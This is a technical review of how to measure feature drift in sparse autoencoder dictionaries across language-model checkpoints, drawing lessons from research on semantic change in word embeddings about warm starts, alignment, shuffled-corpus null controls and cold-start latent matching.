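Some clustering methods smooth results over time without an explicit smoothing term. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish evolutionary methods, most of which cluster every snapshot from scratch with an explicit preference for continuity, from dynamic methods, which update the previous clusters. Most dynamic methods are meant to save computing time, but in many cases updating earlier information "implicitly also leads to temporal smoothness", according to their survey. Warm-starting dictionaries is also meant to save computing time and has the same smoothing effect.

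A researcher can report the weight α, set it to zero and rerun the analysis, as Xu, Kliger and Hero did in their comparisons. With a warm start, this weight is implicit in the refit budget. A fixed budget also shares the main fault of a fixed weight, because the fit gets no extra training at the checkpoint where the model changes most.

When Xu, Kliger and Hero use k-means, they start it from the previous clusters, so the past affects the result through the starting point as well as through the explicit weight α. The starting point's effect is probably modest, because k-means runs until the clusters stop changing, but it can still determine which of several local optima the method reaches.

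Zhao and colleagues separate the search for a good fit from the preference for continuity. Their method keeps a population of candidate clusterings, some inherited from the previous time step and the rest random. It improves them on the present data alone until the last round, when it also scores them on the earlier data. Inherited candidates therefore compete with candidates that never depended on the past. For SAEs, the nearest equivalent would be to fit both a warm-started and a cold-started dictionary at each checkpoint and compare their fidelity before considering continuity. This would give up the saving in computing time that made the warm start attractive.

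## What research on changing word meanings found about warm starts

Researchers who measure how words change meaning have had to choose between warm and cold starts since at least 2014, and they have compared the two directly. They usually use word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of texts. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors. If researchers fit one embedding per decade, they can measure how much a word changed between two decades by the cosine distance (1 − cos) between its vectors.

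### Three ways to make periods comparable

The axes of an embedding are arbitrary, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their similarities unchanged. Separate fits to text from two decades could therefore give "ship" unrelated vectors even if people used the word the same way in both.

One solution is a warm start. Kim, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models*, sampled 10 million five-word sequences of English fiction for each year from 1850 to 2009 and began each year's fit from the previous year's vectors. Between 1900 and 2009, "checked", "gay" and "cell" were among the words that moved most, while "by" and "than" moved least. Within each year, they trained until the average angle between a word's vectors on successive passes fell below a threshold. This rule adapts to each year better than a fixed refit budget, but a vector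 may turn only slightly because its word is rare, not because it has settled, and the average doesn't separate the two cases.

The main risk is that a warm start makes a feature look continuous when it isn't. Kim and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a word drops out of use, its vector receives no more updates, and the word appears not to have changed. Something similar could happen to a latent that stops firing. Its decoder direction would stay the same, so the latent would look unchanged in a comparison of directions, even though its activity would show that it was dead.

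Another solution is to fit each decade separately and then rotate one embedding onto the other, as Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) did in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. Let A and B hold the vectors for two decades, with one row per word in the same order. The alignment step finds

W* = the orthogonal matrix W that minimises ‖BW − A‖²

An orthogonal matrix does not change the length of any vector, so this is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between each word's two vectors. The singular value decomposition BᵀA = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, W* = UVᵀ. Distances within each decade stay the same. This alignment can invent drift, because separate fits differ by more than a rotation and the remaining difference counts as change. Words that really changed also affect W, which can make stable words appear to move.

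A third method avoids alignment by fitting all the decades together. *Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) tags each target word with its decade, such as "computer" with 1920, but leaves the surrounding words untagged. One fit then produces a vector for each target word in each decade. The method assumes that the surrounding words keep their meanings. If a target word and its usual neighbours changed meaning together, its contexts would look the same and the method would miss the change.

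### How the methods compared

Shoemark, Liza and colleagues (2019), in *Room to Glo*, found that separately trained and aligned embeddings performed better than continuously trained ones over long periods. This matters for checkpoints because covering a whole training run can take a chain of dozens of warm-started dictionaries.

Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues tested more methods against human judgements in *A Wind of Change* (2019). For their main dataset of 22 German words, annotators had rated how closely related two uses of a word were, both within and between the periods 1750–1799 and 1850–1899. A second dataset compared general German with cooking texts. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's ordering of the words and the annotators' ordering, where 1 is perfect agreement.

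| Method | Change over time | General to cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits, then rotation | 0.618 | 0.590 |
| Joint fit with marked target words | 0.468 | 0.492 |
| Separate fits, no alignment | 0.254 | 0.285 |
| Warm start | −0.017 | 0.082 |

The warm start did worse than no alignment. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the first three average over three kinds of embedding, while the warm start applies only to one, skip-gram. But skip-gram scored highest of the three when combined with rotation, averaging 0.723 on the first dataset, so comparing only skip-gram results would make the warm start look even worse.

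A correlation near zero means that the vectors' movements were almost unrelated to changes in meaning, not that the warm start kept every vector still. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected that word frequency was responsible, since a word that is frequent in the later texts receives more updates and so moves further from its starting vector. However, training for 20 passes instead of 5 did not improve the results.

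### How frequency interacts with the starting point

*IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues, 2020) later tested this explanation with warm-started embeddings of between 5 and 1,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, measured change depended more on word frequency, and agreement with the annotators fell. When the researchers altered the texts so that every target word appeared 200 times, the frequency bias disappeared. Adding a rotation after training did not restore performance, so they also ruled out a general drift of the whole embedding. At low dimensions, more training passes reduced the bias, but they could not explain why. Longer training may let rare words catch up with frequent ones.

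Skip-gram learns two vectors per word, one for when it is the target and one for when it is part of another word's context. Schlechtweg and colleagues carried over only the target vectors and started the context vectors from random values. The target vectors therefore had to adapt to meaningless contexts at first, which could have moved them even where usage had not changed. Kaiser and colleagues later carried over both sets. Jain (2020), in *GloVeInit at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, also initialised the whole model, using a different kind of embedding, and ranked 13th and 10th out of 33 teams on the two parts of a shared task. Refitting an SAE by keeping its decoder but restarting its encoder might cause the same problem as the partial warm start.

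After tuning, the warm start reached an average correlation of 0.58 across four languages, compared with 0.56 for rotation and 0.54 for joint training. Kaiser suggests in an undergraduate thesis that too many dimensions may explain the poor results in both 2019 comparisons. But the researchers did this tuning after the competition, when they could see the scores. Their warm-started entry in the competition itself had averaged 0.37. A warm start can work well, but finding the right settings required known answers, which researchers rarely have for the features of a language model.

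Kaiser, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings*, traced the frequency bias to the length of the initial vectors. The bias fell to zero when they set all the vectors to the same length before retraining. Length probably matters because a small update of size s, at right angles to a vector of length L, turns the vector by an angle of about s/L. A long vector therefore needs many updates to change direction, and only frequent words receive that many. SAEs usually hold decoder directions at length one, so vector length should cause this bias only in their encoders.

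The same study also started both periods from a third embedding, fitted to the two periods' texts combined. The best correlation was 0.70 for German and 0.40 for English, compared with 0.77 and 0.42 for an ordinary warm start. Starting every checkpoint's dictionary from a common one would keep the numbering of latents the same without passing errors from one checkpoint to the next. But it could still create false continuity, because a shared start alone can keep dictionaries similar.

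### Corpora in which nothing changed

Frequency can also mislead researchers who fit each period separately. The best evidence comes from an experiment on proposed laws of semantic change. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky had found that a word's rate of change followed

rate of change ∝ (frequency)ᵃ × (polysemy)ᵇ

with a between −1.24 and −0.30 and b between 0.08 and 0.53, depending on the language and texts. Polysemy means having several meanings, which they estimated from the variety of a word's contexts. Frequent words therefore seemed to change more slowly (the law of conformity), and words with many meanings faster (the law of innovation). Other researchers had proposed a law of prototypicality, under which words that are typical of their category, as "robin" is of birds, change less.

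*Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) tested all three laws on texts that could contain no change over time. The researchers began with English fiction from 1900 to 1999, sampling 10 million five-word sequences per year and grouping them by decade. For one control, they shuffled the sequences across decades, so each artificial decade mixed text from the whole century. For another, they drew 30 samples of 10 million sequences from 1999 alone. They then measured change as if the samples came from different periods.

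Shuffling removes the link between a word's use and its date but preserves the sample sizes, the vocabulary and the variety of uses. Any change still measured in the shuffled texts must therefore come from sampling or from the method itself, and a relationship that is equally strong in those texts is not evidence about history. As expected, measured change was smaller and less variable in the shuffled texts than in the real ones and roughly constant across decades, but it was still clearly above zero.

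It could not have been zero. Let x and y be vectors of length one for the same word, fitted to two independent samples of the same texts. Then

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y = 2 × (cosine distance)

The average of ‖x − y‖² is also twice the total variance of the vector's entries, so

average cosine distance = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + … + Var(xₙ)

Sampling noise alone makes words appear to change meaning. The effect is usually larger for rare words, because their vectors are based on fewer examples and so vary more between samples. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall prove this relationship between frequency and apparent change for vectors of raw word counts.

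In the real texts, the correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748. In the shuffled texts, it was −0.747. They also measured how much of the variation in change scores each proposed law could explain:

| Predictors of change | Real texts | Shuffled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and polysemy | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% |

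Most of the apparent effect remained after shuffling removed the history. The small differences between the columns could reflect real effects, but much weaker ones than the laws' supporters had reported. Polysemy added little once frequency was in the model. These results come from embeddings that compress the counts of neighbouring words into 300 dimensions. Without that compression, frequency explained 8% of the variation in the real texts and none in the shuffled ones. Much of the relationship with frequency came from the compression, which distorted rare words more than common ones.

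The experiment is less conclusive about the original evidence for the law of conformity, which came from warm-started vectors. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky argued that starting each decade's vectors from the previous decade's protected their results from the noise in rare words. In a footnote, they conceded that the bias might be in the opposite direction, because frequent words receive more updates, which would have made the law harder to detect. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall report similar results for skip-gram but no warm-started fit, so they showed that noise can produce the law without showing that it did in the original study.

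Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) still considered the debate open in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*. *Word Embeddings* (2020), based on more than 10,000 trained models, reports confirming the law of conformity after separating real change from such artefacts. By contrast, *Dialectograms* (2023), which compares communities instead of periods, attributes the correlation between frequency and measured change to the embedding models.

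Shuffling can also expose a method that gives the right answers for the wrong reason. When Schlechtweg and colleagues shuffled the sentences containing their target words, the correlation with human judgements of change over time fell from 0.816 to 0.180, as it should. For the cooking texts, it fell only from 0.767 to 0.763. Word frequency explained part of this, since reducing every target word to about 50 uses in each corpus lowered the correlation to 0.576. The remaining correlation points to a possible weakness in the control. If a word had a different meaning in each corpus, shuffling gives it both meanings in each, and that mixture may affect a method's results.

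Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues compared methods by the difference in measured change between real and shuffled texts. For skip-gram, the difference was 0.059 with joint training and 0.033 with rotation. This measure is better than low noise alone, because a fit that never changed would have no noise but would also score zero.

They then simulated changes in meaning by gradually giving 356 words the contexts of other words. They made another 356 words more frequent at the same rate without giving them a new meaning. The rotation method correctly classified only 37% of these stable words and joint training 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both methods detected most of the simulated changes. The researchers also treated the smoother history from joint training as a sign of quality. That is weaker evidence, because a method that smoothed over real jumps would also produce a smooth history.

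### What carries over to dictionaries

The closest equivalent of the samples from 1999 is to draw several sets of activations from one checkpoint and fit dictionaries to them in the usual way, including any warm start. This null step measures invented drift, because the model is the same throughout. Planted changes are more informative about invented continuity.

Frequency is likely to be a confound for dictionaries too, so researchers should compare a latent's measured change with that of other latents that are active about equally often. Rare latents should appear to change more than common ones under cold starts, because their directions are noisier, and less under warm starts, because they receive fewer updates. If switching between cold and warm starts reversed the relationship between activity and change, the fitting method would have to be producing at least one of the two patterns.

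Unlike words, dictionary latents have no fixed names. "Gay" is the same string in 1900 and 2009, so its two vectors belong together however they were produced, and the warm start only has to put them in comparable coordinates. In a dictionary, the warm start also determines which latents count as the same, so it can create a false identity as well as a false similarity. Rotation depends on known pairs too. Each word's two vectors form an obvious pair, but a researcher would have to match latents before rotating one dictionary onto another, and bad matches would distort the rotation. Using activations avoids this problem, because the same token in the same passage provides a known pair at any two checkpoints.

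## Change that comes from refitting the tool

Refitting can move a dictionary's directions even if the model has not changed. Each refit draws different batches of activations, and its gradients are noisy. The earlier fit may also have stopped before its directions settled. This is easy to do because Liu found that reconstruction loss levels off long before the directions do. A researcher who compares the dictionaries of two checkpoints will count all of this movement as change in the model.

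### The null step

The null step measures this invented drift. Suppose a researcher has fitted a dictionary S₀ to the activations A₀ of a base model and wants to study a fine-tuned checkpoint with activations A₁. The researcher runs two refits with the same budget, learning rate and other settings:

real step: S₁ = Fit(A₁, S₀)

null step: N₁ = Fit(A₀, S₀)

The model is the same before and after the null step, so any difference between S₀ and N₁ comes from refitting.

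The null step must also sample its data in the same way as the real one. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo used crosscoders to look for features specific to one of two models, then ran two controls with the base model on both sides. When both sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders found any model-specific features. When the two sides received separate halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50–200 times as many as in the real comparison between the base model and its fine-tuned version. The real comparison used paired activations, so the control with separate halves introduced a difference that the real comparison didn't have. If each real refit uses fresh text, the null refit should too. Reusing the text that S₀ was fitted to would probably make the null change too small.

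### The 2026 study

*Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous 2026 paper, applied the null step to fine-tuning. Its public artifact, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, contains 112 warm-started dictionaries from five fine-tuning chains. One chain, with eight checkpoints, follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The other four, with eight, six, three and three checkpoints, follow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For each of the 28 checkpoints, the researchers fitted one dictionary at each of layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, using activations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

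For the control, they refitted the base model's dictionary on the unchanged base model with 11 or 12 random seeds per layer (the artifact gives both numbers). They also ran null chains of seven successive refits, with three seeds per layer, which can show whether invented drift accumulates. If each refit randomly moved a latent's direction to a cosine of 0.95 with its previous direction, as in the earlier example, its cosine with the original direction would be about 0.70 after seven refits. Many latents would then fall below the usual 0.7 threshold for a match, even though the model had never changed. If the drift levelled off instead, the early movement would probably be the dictionary finishing its training.

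The researchers quote their main comparison as a "share", which the artifact does not define. They do note that the decoder cosine and the fraction of dead latents at each step are enough to calculate it. Since they treat all null drift as the effect of retraining, the most likely definition is

share = (average change in the null steps) / (average change in the real steps)

where change is 1 − cos for each latent's decoder direction. On this reading, a share of 95% means that refitting on an unchanged model produced 95% as much average movement as refitting on the fine-tuned checkpoints. It does not mean that 95% of latents stayed the same.

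In the artifact, refitting accounts for a raw share of 95.1% of the average movement at layer 18 for JumpReLU dictionaries, in which each latent has its own learned activation threshold. Correcting for frozen latents lowers the share to 91.3%, which still leaves less than a tenth of the movement for fine-tuning to explain.

### Why frozen latents distort the average

A dead latent usually keeps its decoder direction, so it counts as zero change and lowers the average. If 40% of the latents in a dictionary are dead and the rest change by 0.10, the average change is 0.06.

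The share is distorted when the real and null refits have different numbers of dead latents. Suppose the live latents change by 0.10 in both, but 20% of latents are dead in the null refit and 40% in the real one. The averages are 0.08 and 0.06, which gives a nonsensical share of 133%. Dividing each average by its fraction of live latents restores the correct figure of 100%. If f is the fraction of dead latents, the correction is

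corrected share = raw share × (1 − f in the real steps) / (1 − f in the null steps)

The drop from 95.1% to 91.3% then implies that the fraction of live latents was about 4% lower in the real refits. Without the correction, the extra dead latents made the real change look smaller and retraining look more important.

The correction does not help with latents that activate only a few times during a refit. They count as live but barely move, so the average still depends on how many of them there are. Dead latents have the opposite effect in comparisons between cold starts, because they remain at unrelated random directions and make the dictionaries look less alike. Brzozowski and Chung mention this as a possible reason researchers disagree about whether top-k SAEs are more consistent than older designs.

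### Tests of direction and reward

Because a high share leaves open whether the small remainder is real, the researchers tested whether latents in the real chains moved in a common direction. They ran four real and four null chains at layer 18, using different seeds but the same base dictionary, so latents with the same number had the same starting direction.

The expected result follows from the share. Write the movement of one latent in one chain as m + n, where m is the movement caused by the change in the model and n is noise specific to that seed. For directions of length one, 1 − cos is half the squared length of the movement. If the noise is unrelated to m and between seeds, then on average

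share = ‖n‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖n‖²)

cosine between the movements in two real chains ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖n‖²) = 1 − share

If the share is 95%, the cosine between real chains should therefore be only about 0.05. For a single latent, this would be hard to distinguish from chance, since two random directions in the model's 896 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. But it should be detectable when averaged over the dictionary's 7,168 latents. The null chains are still necessary, because an unfinished base dictionary could move in the same direction under every seed even if the model did not change.

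One of the reinforcement-learning chains used shuffled rewards, which breaks the link between a good answer and its reward. The model's weights still change, but the training should teach it little about mathematics. If the dictionaries for this chain moved as much as those for the other chains, the amount of movement would not be evidence of learning. This control can fail if spurious rewards improve the model's accuracy, as they did in earlier work that Du and colleagues cite. The artifact's description gives no results for either the direction test or the shuffled-reward chain.

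A similar experiment on weights suggests that the direction of a change can help distinguish updates that look alike in size or shape. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained a small model on people's preferences between answers, then repeated the training with half the preferences swapped at random. One measure of how widely a weight update spreads over different directions was 0.053 with the real preferences and 0.055 with the swapped ones, compared with 0.436 for random noise. Both updates differed clearly from noise, but their shapes did not show which model had learned anything. A comparison that used the updates' signs did distinguish them.

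### How far the result extends

The researchers published their dictionaries and the code to recalculate every number in the paper, so their anonymity is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that they repeated the dictionary fits but not the fine-tuning. Every real chain comes from the same sequence of checkpoints, so agreement between seeds could reflect something peculiar to that training run. They also exclude layer 23 from their conclusions, because the mean dominates its activations and none of their SAEs reconstructed it acceptably.

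The 91.3% should not be applied to other studies without a new null step, because the share depends on both how much the model changed and how noisy the refit is. When the model barely changes, the share approaches 100% even if the tool is precise. Fine-tuning may be such a case, since Du and colleagues found substantial changes in only about ten features when they used one fixed dictionary to track a model through reinforcement learning. During early pretraining, when the model changes much more, the same refitting noise could account for a small share.

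Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) provide the missing repetitions of fine-tuning in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used SAEs trained on the base model and never refitted them, so none of the change they measured came from refitting. For each version of Qwen3-1.7B, they listed the 10,000 pairs of latents at two layers that were most strongly active together. They measured the distance between two versions as the share of all pairs on their lists that appeared on only one list. The base model was 0.057–0.061 from its supervised fine-tuned versions, but fine-tuned versions that differed only in their random seed were 0.034–0.038 apart, a variation that a null step on a fixed model would miss.

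Supervised fine-tuning still had a clear effect, because every fine-tuned version was further from the base than from any other fine-tuned version. After 29 steps of preference training, only one of four versions met a similar test. Chen and colleagues also found that rebuilding a list on a different type of graphics processor could change it about as much as a new training seed did. They withdrew an earlier finding that preference training had more effect with more steps, because the hardware could explain the increase. The recipe for a null step should therefore include the hardware.

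### How one chain can make both errors

The loss is nearly flat in some directions, so the data have little influence on where a warm-started latent ends up along them. The latent can therefore stay near its starting point, or drift away if noise moves it.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain one source of flatness with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity. Let W hold its decoder directions, which are perpendicular and of length one, and let Q be a rotation. The autoencoder reconstructs an activation x as WWᵀx. If every direction rotates within the subspace they share, W becomes WQ, and

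(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction is identical, although each latent now has a different direction. In a real SAE, some rotations give sparser activations than others, so the loss is not exactly flat across rotations.

They trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and refitted the original dictionary at each generation. They did the same refits on a matched series of models trained on real text, so comparing the two series should largely cancel the average effect of refitting. Refitting removed most of the difference in reconstruction. Classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but those that used only a few still did worse on the models trained on synthetic text. The information was still in the dictionary but was spread over more latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the results varied by layer and measure.

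Adding noise to the earlier quadratic model of a refit shows how the two errors combine. Each step now adds random movement of typical size ηs, where s is the size of the gradient noise, and every later step shrinks that movement by the same factor as the starting error, 1 − ηh. After k steps, the variance of the accumulated noise is

η²s² × [1 + (1 − ηh)² + (1 − ηh)⁴ + … + (1 − ηh)²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾]

The table uses η = 0.01 and k = 1,000 as before, sets s to 1, and covers the case where the parameter's best value has just jumped by 1.

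| Curvature h | Movement caused by the jump | Typical movement caused by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the refit misses 90% of the real jump and adds random movement three times as large as the part it records. A null step would attribute about 91% of the average squared movement to refitting (the similarity to the artifact's figure is coincidental). That would correctly describe the dictionary but badly understate the change in the model. If the refit had followed the whole jump with the same noise, the share attributed to refitting would have been only 8%. A high share can therefore mean either that the model changed little or that the tool was too slow to follow its changes.

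The table assumes equally strong noise in every row. A rarely active latent has low curvature but also receives little noise, so it is more likely to stay still than to wander. Active latents that can rotate together within a shared subspace are more likely to show both errors. Brzozowski and Chung's results on Pythia-160M are consistent with this. Dictionaries they started from identical decoders moved apart on an unchanged model but stayed closer together than dictionaries with random starts.

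### Why subtracting the average is not enough

Suppose the latents in a dictionary of 10,000 change by an average of 0.040 in a real step and 0.038 in a null step. The null average is 95% of the real one, and the difference is 0.002. An auditor would need to know whether this difference came from every latent moving slightly more in the real step, or from about 21 latents turning at right angles to their old directions while the other 9,979 moved only as much as they did in the null step.

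Some latents are much noisier than others, so subtracting the average null change from each latent does not show whether its change comes from refitting. The table shows two latents, each with five null refits.

| | Latent 812 | Latent 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the real step | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| Real change minus the dictionary's average null change | 0.112 | −0.008 |
| Latent's own average null change | 0.100 | 0.002 |
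| Real change minus the latent's own null change | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Standard deviation of its null changes | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Smallest reliable difference | 0.165 | 0.004 |

The last row applies a rule that Chanin uses for SAE test scores. With five repetitions and a standard deviation of s, two single results must differ by about 3.93s to be distinguishable at the 95% level. Compared with their own null refits, latent 812 moved by an amount that noise could explain, while latent 90 moved much more than that. Subtracting the dictionary's average instead makes latent 812 look important and latent 90 look unchanged.

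Even with a separate null for each latent, testing thousands of latents at once produces false positives. At the 95% level, about 500 of 10,000 unchanged latents would appear to have changed. Chen and colleagues point out a related limit for tests that make no assumption about the shape of the noise. If the model did not change, a real refit is one more run of the same procedure, so for each latent it has a 1 in 13 chance of showing a larger change than all 12 null refits. Among the 7,168 latents in the 2026 study's dictionaries, about 550 would do so by chance. Reducing that number to one would take 7,167 null refits.

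Researchers can reduce the number of refits by pooling latents that are similarly active and similarly noisy. They can also use the null step to shortlist latents, then test those directly on the model. Barez and colleagues recommend further validation for any feature that appears in only one of two models, because dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction has rotated.

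## Fitting each checkpoint separately and matching the results

A researcher who uses cold starts proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit a dictionary to each checkpoint from fresh random parameters, and set aside the dead latents.
2. For two neighbouring checkpoints, compute the similarity of every latent in the earlier dictionary to every latent in the later one, using either directions or firing patterns.
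3. Pair the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds this pairing.
4. Keep only the pairs above a threshold. An unmatched latent in the earlier dictionary counts as a death, and an unmatched latent in the later one as a birth.

The third step maximises total similarity, so it may not pair a latent with its nearest neighbour. Suppose old latents A and B have similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 to new latent C, but 0.80 and 0.20 to new latent D. Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for a total of 1.10. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.65, so the algorithm returns the second pairing. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found that the choice between this method and nearest-neighbour matching rarely matters in practice.

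### Persistence without inheritance

Stecher and colleagues applied this procedure to four layers in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. They matched latents by firing pattern, with a threshold of 0.5. A chain of matches forms a lineage, which they call persistent if it is stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

Births per training step fell roughly 40-fold early on, then about tenfold more. Part of this decline comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. If every interval produced the same number of births, the rate per step would still drop ninefold from a 1,000-step interval to a 9,000-step one. But the counts fell too. Weighted by the number of tokens on which the new latents were active, births in the smaller model went from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second and 91,000 in the last four combined.

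Stecher and colleagues found 51 persistent latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Of these, 37 and 29 respectively were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly. The definition of persistence favours latents that appear early, because a lineage has to begin by step 40,000 to appear at four checkpoints. They also report that the share present by step 1,000 rises to 100% if a lineage must appear at all six checkpoints, but this is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of the six.

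To test whether the persistent latents matter, they removed all of them from all four layers at once and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss. They compared this with removing similar numbers of non-persistent roots and of leaves. Non-persistent roots also have firing patterns that contain those of many other latents, but their lineages were shorter. Leaves have firing patterns that contain no other latent's. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals. For scale, the smaller model's final loss is about 2.9 nats.

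| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent latents clearly matter more than either comparison group. In the smaller one, their interval overlaps with that of the non-persistent roots, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker. The increase in loss from removing the smaller model's persistent latents also came almost entirely from 19 that were hard to interpret, many of them active on character fragments or encoding errors. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17).

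The persistent latents' firing patterns had nearly settled by step 1,000, but their decoder directions kept changing until the end. When Stecher and colleagues gave the final dictionaries the decoder directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the latents. Their selection method may exaggerate this contrast, since it required matches to have similar firing patterns but not similar directions. An appendix lists a "monotonically sharpening decoder" among the criteria for the group, although the main definition doesn't mention it. Some extra criterion does seem to have applied, because they report that 43% of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end. That implies about 340 surviving lineages in the smaller model, far more than the 51 in the group.

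The continuity of firing patterns is still important evidence, because no dictionary started from an earlier one. Stecher and colleagues don't say whether each fit used different random values, and reusing the same values would have created a hidden common start. But a common start would probably have kept the directions more alike, especially in fits of only 4,000 steps with 64 activations each, and the directions at step 1,000 were almost unrelated to the final ones. Some of the latents may have persisted for a less interesting reason. A latent for encoding errors needs only the identity of the current token, which even an untrained model passes on, and about a third of the persistent latents were already weakly active at step 0.

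In an appendix, Stecher and colleagues repeat the analysis with three more random initialisations for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, and in the larger model, removing them always hurt performance more than removing the non-persistent roots. They do not specify whether they reinitialised the SAEs or the language models. They also report how many latents persisted, but not whether the same ones did each time.

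Their method also detected an abrupt change. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents at layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss kept improving. Measurements that don't involve an SAE confirm that the layer changed: its largest activation fell from 108 to 15.3, and the effective number of dimensions its activations occupied fell from 84 to 28. Training the SAE on ten times as much data left 38 active latents at the final checkpoint instead of 37, so undertraining the SAE did not cause the drop. This change affected a whole layer, though, and a change in one feature would be much harder to separate from the noise of refitting.

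### Births and deaths in an unchanged model

The main drawback of cold starts is that features can seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints when they haven't. Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia-160M SAEs share 42% of their features, so a researcher who mistook them for SAEs from successive checkpoints would report that 58% of the features had died.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this noise for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial values, and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95 with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training shrank this unstable group, but it levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

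Suppose that two cold-started dictionaries of 10,000 latents each match on 70% of their latents when trained on the same checkpoint, and on 65% when trained on successive checkpoints. A researcher who ignored the first figure would report 3,500 feature deaths and 3,500 births. But we would expect 3,000 of each even if the model had not changed, so the excess is 500 of each.

Even this excess is hard to interpret. If match rates on one checkpoint vary from 66% to 74% across pairs of seeds, 65% is barely outside the normal range. If they hardly vary, the drop is probably real, but it doesn't show which 500 latents changed. Anywhere from none to all of the 3,000 latents that would not have matched anyway might also correspond to features that changed, so a 65% match rate is compatible with a change in 5% to 35% of the latents.

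Reappearance rates make it easier to judge a single latent. If a latent reappears in 98% of refits to one checkpoint but is missing at the next, refitting alone would lose it only 2% of the time. For a latent that reappears in 30% of refits, that figure is 70%. Measuring these rates requires fitting many dictionaries to at least one checkpoint, and testing thousands of latents requires a separate correction.

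This noise makes another of Stecher and colleagues' results harder to interpret. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest latents at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. They suggest that training selects broad features. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reliably reappear are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar tendency, with many exceptions. Broad latents might therefore survive more often even if the model never changed. To separate the two explanations, Stecher and colleagues would need survival rates for a series of cold-started dictionaries fitted to one checkpoint.

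### How the threshold sets the rate of change

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) matched SAEs trained on small amounts of data to a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Under the loose rule, a latent has a counterpart if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights select the same latent in the other SAE. The strict rule also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. The model was identical throughout, so every unmatched latent in the table would be a false death.

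| Activations used for the smaller fit | Unmatched under the loose rule | Unmatched under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 33.4% | 97.8% |
| 25 million | 19.9% | 83.1% |
| 50 million | 16.5% | 71.1% |

With 5 million activations, either a third of the features or nearly all of them seem to have died, depending on the matching rule. The loose rule accepts some poor matches, such as a latent for medical topics paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Its figures may also be too favourable because the SAEs probably shared their initial values. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same latent number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely with separate random starts.

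Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cosine threshold and found that raising it made more latents look unstable for every SAE design. The designs' ranking stayed the same, so comparing designs under a single rule is safer than relying on absolute rates. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures for each pair of dictionaries: the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass the strict rule. Reporting all three shows how much a result depends on the rule. But the measures ignore the sign of the cosine, so two latents that push an activation in opposite directions could count as the same.

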